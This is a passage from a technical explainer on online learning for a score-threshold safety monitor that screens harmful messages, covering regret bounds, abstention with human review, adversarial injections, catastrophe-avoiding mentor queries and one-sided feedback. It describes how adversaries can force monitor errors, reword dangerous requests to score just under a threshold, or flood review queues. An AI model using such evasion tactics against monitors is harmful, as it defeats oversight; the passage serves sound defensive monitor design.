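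The same applies to sampling and rounding errors inside the classifier, since these also affect only what the learner sees. It also applies to the float32 bounds. After about 30 rounds of the midpoint strategy, the remaining messages all have the same stored score, but half are harmful and half are harmless. No threshold on the stored scores fits these labels, so the limit of 29 mistakes no longer applies.

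Noise reduces the number of errors only if it comes from the sender's imprecision, because then a threshold can still fit all the labels.

An operator can't easily check for this kind of imprecision in a log. Smoothness depends on the range of scores that could have come next, given everything before, and a log contains only the one that did. A sender who worked through the scores 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on would produce an even histogram while choosing every score exactly. A better test would ask many people to write a message with the same aim, after seeing the same history, and measure how widely their scores spread, though the result would describe only the people who took part.

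## Abstention and human review when one miss matters

On a million float32 scores, Hedge's regret is at most about 3,200, or 0.3% of messages, which is a success by the standards of online learning. But for a monitor that screens for help with building weapons, even a few misses among those extra errors could be a disaster.

A plain error count also doesn't distinguish the monitor's false alarms from its misses. Suppose the best threshold makes 4,900 false alarms and 100 misses. A learner with 5,000 misses and no false alarms makes the same number of errors, so it has zero regret.

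An operator can give misses more weight. Hedge works with any losses between 0 and 1, so a miss could count as 1 and a false alarm as 0.01. The learner then competes with the threshold that has the lowest weighted loss, which will usually be a lower threshold. But the regret bound is still 3,200, and since each miss counts as 1, it permits 3,200 extra misses.

A monitor can do much better if it may also *abstain*, meaning it holds a message until a human reviewer decides. Abstaining takes time, but it lets a harmful message through only if the reviewer is wrong.

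### Trading mistakes for abstentions

Zhang and Chaudhuri work out how many abstentions it takes to keep mistakes below a chosen limit. Suppose there are n candidate thresholds, one of them fits every label, and the learner may make at most k mistakes. They count the rounds in which the learner either errs or abstains. The number an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner is the largest m for which

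$$\binom m0+\binom m1+\dots+\binom m{k+1}\;\le\;n.$$

When no mistakes are allowed (k = 0), the left side is 1 + m, so with 1,000 thresholds the learner can abstain up to 999 times. That number falls steeply if the learner is allowed one or two mistakes.

| Mistakes allowed | Mistakes plus abstentions, 1,000 thresholds | Mistakes plus abstentions, float32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 1,065,353,217 |
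| 1 | 44 | 46,159 |
| 2 | 18 | 1,855 |
| 3 | 12 | 400 |

A learner that must never make a mistake has to abstain whenever the remaining thresholds classify a message differently. The adversary can present harmless messages in increasing order of score, so that each label eliminates only one threshold.

With one mistake allowed, the learner can risk a prediction when a mistake would leave few thresholds. A new score divides the surviving thresholds into those that flag it and those that pass it. If the smaller group has at most 44 members, the learner predicts the larger group's label. A mistake then leaves at most 44 thresholds, which require at most 43 abstentions. If both groups have at least 45 members, the learner abstains, and either label eliminates at least 45 thresholds. The next abstention eliminates at least 44, the one after that at least 43, and so on. Since 45 + 44 + … + 1 =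 1,035, the learner abstains at most 44 times for 1,000 thresholds. Zhang and Chaudhuri relate this to the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only a few eggs to break.

A learner can raise false alarms instead of abstaining, in almost the same numbers. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives a learner that never abstains and has separate limits on misses and false alarms. For 1,000 thresholds, it can be limited to no misses and 999 false alarms, one miss and 44 false alarms, or two misses and 18 false alarms.

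On a continuum of thresholds, no finite number of allowed mistakes limits the number of abstentions. Wrong labels cause a similar problem even for finite classes. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that if the best rule is wrong about up to l messages, a learner allowed fewer than l mistakes may have to abstain without limit, even if the class contains only one rule. The adversary always has an exception left, so the learner can never safely trust the rule on a new message.

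Allowing the learner a few more than l mistakes greatly lowers the upper bound on mistakes plus abstentions. If the best of 1,000 thresholds is wrong about at most 10 messages (l = 10), the bound is about 30,000 for a learner allowed 10 mistakes and about 350 for one allowed 12.

### Abstaining on injected messages

These counts treat all abstentions alike, but holding back a suspicious message is usually more acceptable than holding back an ordinary one. In the model of Goel and colleagues, ordinary messages are independent draws from one distribution, and an adversary can inject any number of other messages. At least one rule in the class fits all the labels. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the message was ordinary. The learner receives no indication of which messages were injected.

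For thresholds, the learner stores the highest harmless score and the lowest harmful score seen so far. It abstains on scores between them and predicts everywhere else. It never errs, because all thresholds consistent with the past labels agree outside that gap.

The learner also abstains on few ordinary messages. An ordinary message can land in the gap only if it becomes the highest harmless or the lowest harmful one among all ordinary messages so far. Injected messages can only narrow the gap, so the earlier symmetry argument still applies. The expected number of such abstentions is fewer than 30 in a million rounds, even if the learner has no information about the distribution.

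This is a strong guarantee, since the midpoint adversary can force an error in every round on a learner that can't abstain. However, although the model doesn't penalize abstentions on injected messages, reviewers would have to read each message, and an attacker who can hit the gap repeatedly could fill their queue. The learner also needs the reviewers' verdicts, because the gap never shrinks if the monitor abstains and nobody labels the message.

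Abstaining whenever the surviving rules disagree works badly for richer classes. For example, if a monitor flags a middle band of scores, the band could be almost anywhere until the first harmful message arrives, so the learner would have to abstain on nearly everything. Goel and colleagues suggest predicting "harmless" when a score falls between two harmless neighbours, predicting "harmful" when it falls between two harmful ones, and abstaining otherwise. For a single band, this learner makes at most one mistake, when it discovers the band, and its abstentions on ordinary messages grow only like log T.

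For a general class of VC dimension d, they assume that the learner knows the distribution of ordinary messages. The learner can then measure its uncertainty by the probability that the surviving rules shatter a few fresh ordinary messages. In expectation, it makes at most about d² log T mistakes and 6d abstentions on ordinary messages.

In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of mistakes to order d log T. Their learner combines the shattering probabilities for sets of every size into one potential. For thresholds, the potential is 1 + βw, where w is the probability that an ordinary message lands in the gap and the operator chooses β. The learner abstains if both possible labels would leave at least three-quarters of the potential. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave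 more.

Each mistake therefore removes at least a quarter of the potential, which starts at no more than 1 + β and never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. With β = 10⁶ and a million messages, the bounds are 48 mistakes and two expected abstentions on ordinary messages. The simpler threshold learner would be better for monitoring serious harm, because it abstains fewer than 30 times instead of making up to 48 mistakes. The potential is useful for classes where no such learner exists.

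For some of these classes, the error is much larger when the learner doesn't know the distribution. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) constructs a class of VC dimension 1, made of paths through a tree, on which every learner has a combined error of order √T. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives the first learner with sublinear error against an oblivious adversary for any class of finite VC dimension.

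Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for the hardest classes. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can make order T^α mistakes and order d·T^(1−α) abstentions on ordinary messages. With d = 1 and a million messages, that could mean 1,000 of each, or about 32 mistakes and 32,000 abstentions, up to constant factors. Thresholds are far easier, because a learner can make no mistakes and abstain about log T times.

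### When a mistake may be irreparable

Forty-eight mistakes may be tolerable if each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, but not if each has a one-in-ten chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) include these chances in the objective in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the probability that decision y on input x avoids catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is the product of the payoffs.

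The learner can ask a mentor, such as a human reviewer, who follows a fixed policy m. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The aim is for this total regret to approach zero while the learner asks about a shrinking share of messages. An average risk that approaches zero is not enough, because even at a risk of one in a million per message, the chance of getting through a million messages without a catastrophe is only about 37%. The learner never sees the payoffs and gets feedback only when it asks.

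To learn anything about messages it hasn't asked about, the learner needs an assumption, which Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. Copying the mentor's decision on a similar input x′ may add only a little risk:

$$|\mu_t(x,m(x))-\mu_t(x,m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

For a threshold on a score, this implies that a wrong decision on a request whose score is r away from the mentor's threshold adds at most L·r to the risk. That is plausible if requests with borderline scores are also borderline in harm. It is much less plausible if someone has reworded a dangerous request until it scores just below the threshold, because the request is as dangerous as before.

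Plaut and colleagues require only that *some* numerical description of the input satisfies the assumption, and that description may have many dimensions. But their guarantees weaken quickly as dimensions are added. With ten dimensions, the number of questions over T messages is of order T^(41/42), which is about 720,000 for a million messages, ignoring other factors.

Local generalization alone doesn't make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex, any learner that asks about a vanishing share of inputs has worst-case regret approaching 1. In that worst case, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

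The proof divides the scores from 0 to 1 into many equal sections and sets the right decision in each independently. A wrong decision carries no risk of catastrophe at the edges of a section and the most risk in the middle, where the risk is as high as local generalization allows. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L = 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions over a million uniformly random scores. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. Each error carries an average risk of 1/40,000, but together the errors leave the learner about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

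### Asking about unfamiliar cases

A single threshold can't produce such a pattern of independent sections. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that succeeds if the mentor's policy belongs to a class of finite Littlestone dimension, or if the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are σ-smooth. It runs a version of Hedge on a finite list of rules. For a one-dimensional score and a million messages, each round goes as follows:

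1. With probability 10%, the learner asks the mentor and updates the weights.
2. Otherwise it draws a rule according to the weights and looks at that rule's decision on the new message.
3. If the mentor has already given the same decision on a recorded message within 0.0001 of the new score, the learner follows the rule.
4. If not, it asks the mentor and records the answer.

Hedge limits how often the learner disagrees with the mentor. Asking about unfamiliar messages limits the added risk from each disagreement to 0.0001·L. The total added risk is at most the product of these two limits.

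For a threshold, the regret is of order (L/σ)·T^(−1/3)·log T, and the number of questions is of order T^(5/6), up to logarithmic factors and a factor of 1/σ. For a million messages, T^(5/6) is 100,000. With L = 1 and σ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the regret bound falls below 10% only after about 30 trillion messages.

Plaut and colleagues give a much better guarantee for thresholds in an appendix, with no smoothness assumption at all. The learner divides the scores into buckets of width 1/g, asks once in each bucket it encounters, and repeats the answer for later messages there. Once a bucket has received T/g messages, the learner splits it in half. The half that contains the earlier question keeps its answer, and the learner asks again only if a message arrives in the other half. For scores between 0 and 1 and a mentor who uses a threshold, it asks at most 5g questions, and its regret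 is at most

$$\frac{4LT}{g^2}.$$

With a million messages and g = 10,000, the learner makes at most 50,000 queries and adds at most 0.04·L to the risk of catastrophe. With g = 20,000, it makes at most 100,000 queries and adds at most 0.01·L.

The infinite Littlestone dimension of thresholds doesn't prevent this. The midpoint adversary can still cause many errors, but only on scores ever closer to the mentor's threshold, where local generalization means errors do little harm. The buckets there also keep splitting, which lowers the limit on the harm from each error. The result therefore depends on the assumption that errors near the threshold do little harm.

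Both algorithms also leave the mentor's errors uncorrected. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner's chance is at most 5% plus the regret. The buckets and Hedge also assume that decisions don't affect which situations are possible later, except through the adversary's choices. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where an action can permanently change what happens next. In its results, the regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T.

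### Can a learner guarantee no mistakes at all?

If errors near the boundary can be as serious as any others, the learner must avoid every error. Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible for some simple classes, even when the inputs are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the smoothest possible case. In their example, the mentor flags one band of scores and passes all others, and any disagreement with the mentor is a catastrophe.

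If the scores are divided into 30,000 sections and the mentor flags only one, chosen at random, a learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has at most about a 3% chance of finding that section. About 33 messages will land there, and the learner must either pass them or guess where the section is. It therefore causes a catastrophe with a probability of more than 96%. As the number of rounds T grows, the same argument applies to any learner whose number of questions grows more slowly than T. False alarms count as catastrophes in this example. If only misses did, the learner could avoid catastrophe by flagging everything.

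The example needs a band because, with a single threshold, the learner has no region of scores to overlook. A learner that asks about every message scoring between the highest harmless and lowest harmful scores seen so far never disagrees with a mentor who uses a threshold. If messages are drawn independently, the expected number of questions is below 30 in a million rounds.

A smoothed adversary can make the learner ask more often, but the share of messages it asks about still tends to zero as the number of messages T grows. If we divide the scores into cells of width σε, each score has at most an ε chance of landing in any given cell. A score in the gap either lands in one of the two cells at the gap's ends or reduces the number of whole cells between them, so the expected number of questions is at most 2εT + 1/(σε). With the best choice of ε, this bound is 2√(2T/σ), or about 28,000 for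 a million messages and σ = 0.01.

The learner can therefore make zero mistakes when learning a threshold on smooth scores, but the mentor may have to review up to about 3% of traffic in this case. Against an unrestricted adversary on a continuous score, the same learner may have to ask the mentor about every message. The guarantee also fails if the mentor's decisions don't follow a threshold, for example because harmful and harmless messages receive the same score.

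### When reviewers see only flagged messages

In many review systems, nobody looks at the messages that the monitor passes, so reviewers discover its false alarms but not its misses. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) introduced this kind of feedback in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, where the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Flagging a message corresponds to tasting the apple.

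One-sided feedback is not a problem when messages are drawn independently and a perfect threshold exists. A learner that flags every message scoring above the highest harmless score so far makes only false alarms, so the feedback reveals all its errors. The expected number of errors over a million messages is below 15.

But a single harmless message that scores 0.95 makes this learner pass everything below 0.95 from then on. It will miss any harmful messages in that range, and it will never receive a label that shows the mistake.

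An adversary can exploit one-sided feedback even when a perfect threshold exists. The cautious learner never misses a harmful message, but on float32 scores the adversary can make it raise a false alarm on each of a million messages. A learner that sometimes lets uncertain messages through needs another way to find the harmful ones it missed.

Raman and colleagues describe a conversion by Helmbold and his co-authors that relies on random checks. Start with a learner that makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses when it sees every label. Whenever it would pass a message, flag the message anyway with a small probability p. These checks add up to pT false alarms. Each of the M₋ misses may now happen about 1/p times before a check reveals it. The best choice of p gives a total of at most

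$$M_++2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

expected mistakes. For float32, a learner with at most three misses and 400 false alarms gives about 3,900 mistakes in a million messages. The checks flag about one in 580 of the messages that the learner would otherwise pass, and up to about 1,700 of the mistakes are misses. The lower bound that Raman and colleagues quote from the same work comes to about 430 mistakes for any learner. With full feedback, the best randomized learner expects only 15.

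An operator can reduce the misses by checking more often. If reviewers read 1% of the messages that pass, each of the three underlying misses happens about 100 times on average before someone notices, for a total of about 300. The reviewers read up to 10,000 extra messages. They can do this without blocking the messages, so the checks need not cause false alarms, although the formula counts each check as one.

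For arbitrary labels, Raman and colleagues adapt Hedge so that the learner flags every message with at least a small probability. It also divides each observed error by its probability of flagging that message, which compensates on average for the labels it doesn't see. With N thresholds, its regret is at most 3√(T ln N). For float32 scores and a million messages, this bound is about 13,700, compared with 3,200 for Hedge with full feedback. The minimum flagging probability in this case is about 0.3%.

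On a continuum of thresholds, an adversary can still force mistakes in proportion to T, as it can with full feedback. But one-sided feedback does no harm to a learner that works through a stored backlog in an order it chooses. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies such learners and identifies the classes for which the number of mistakes stays bounded. Thresholds are among them, because the earlier strategy of working down from the highest score makes at most one false alarm and never needs a label for a message that it passes.
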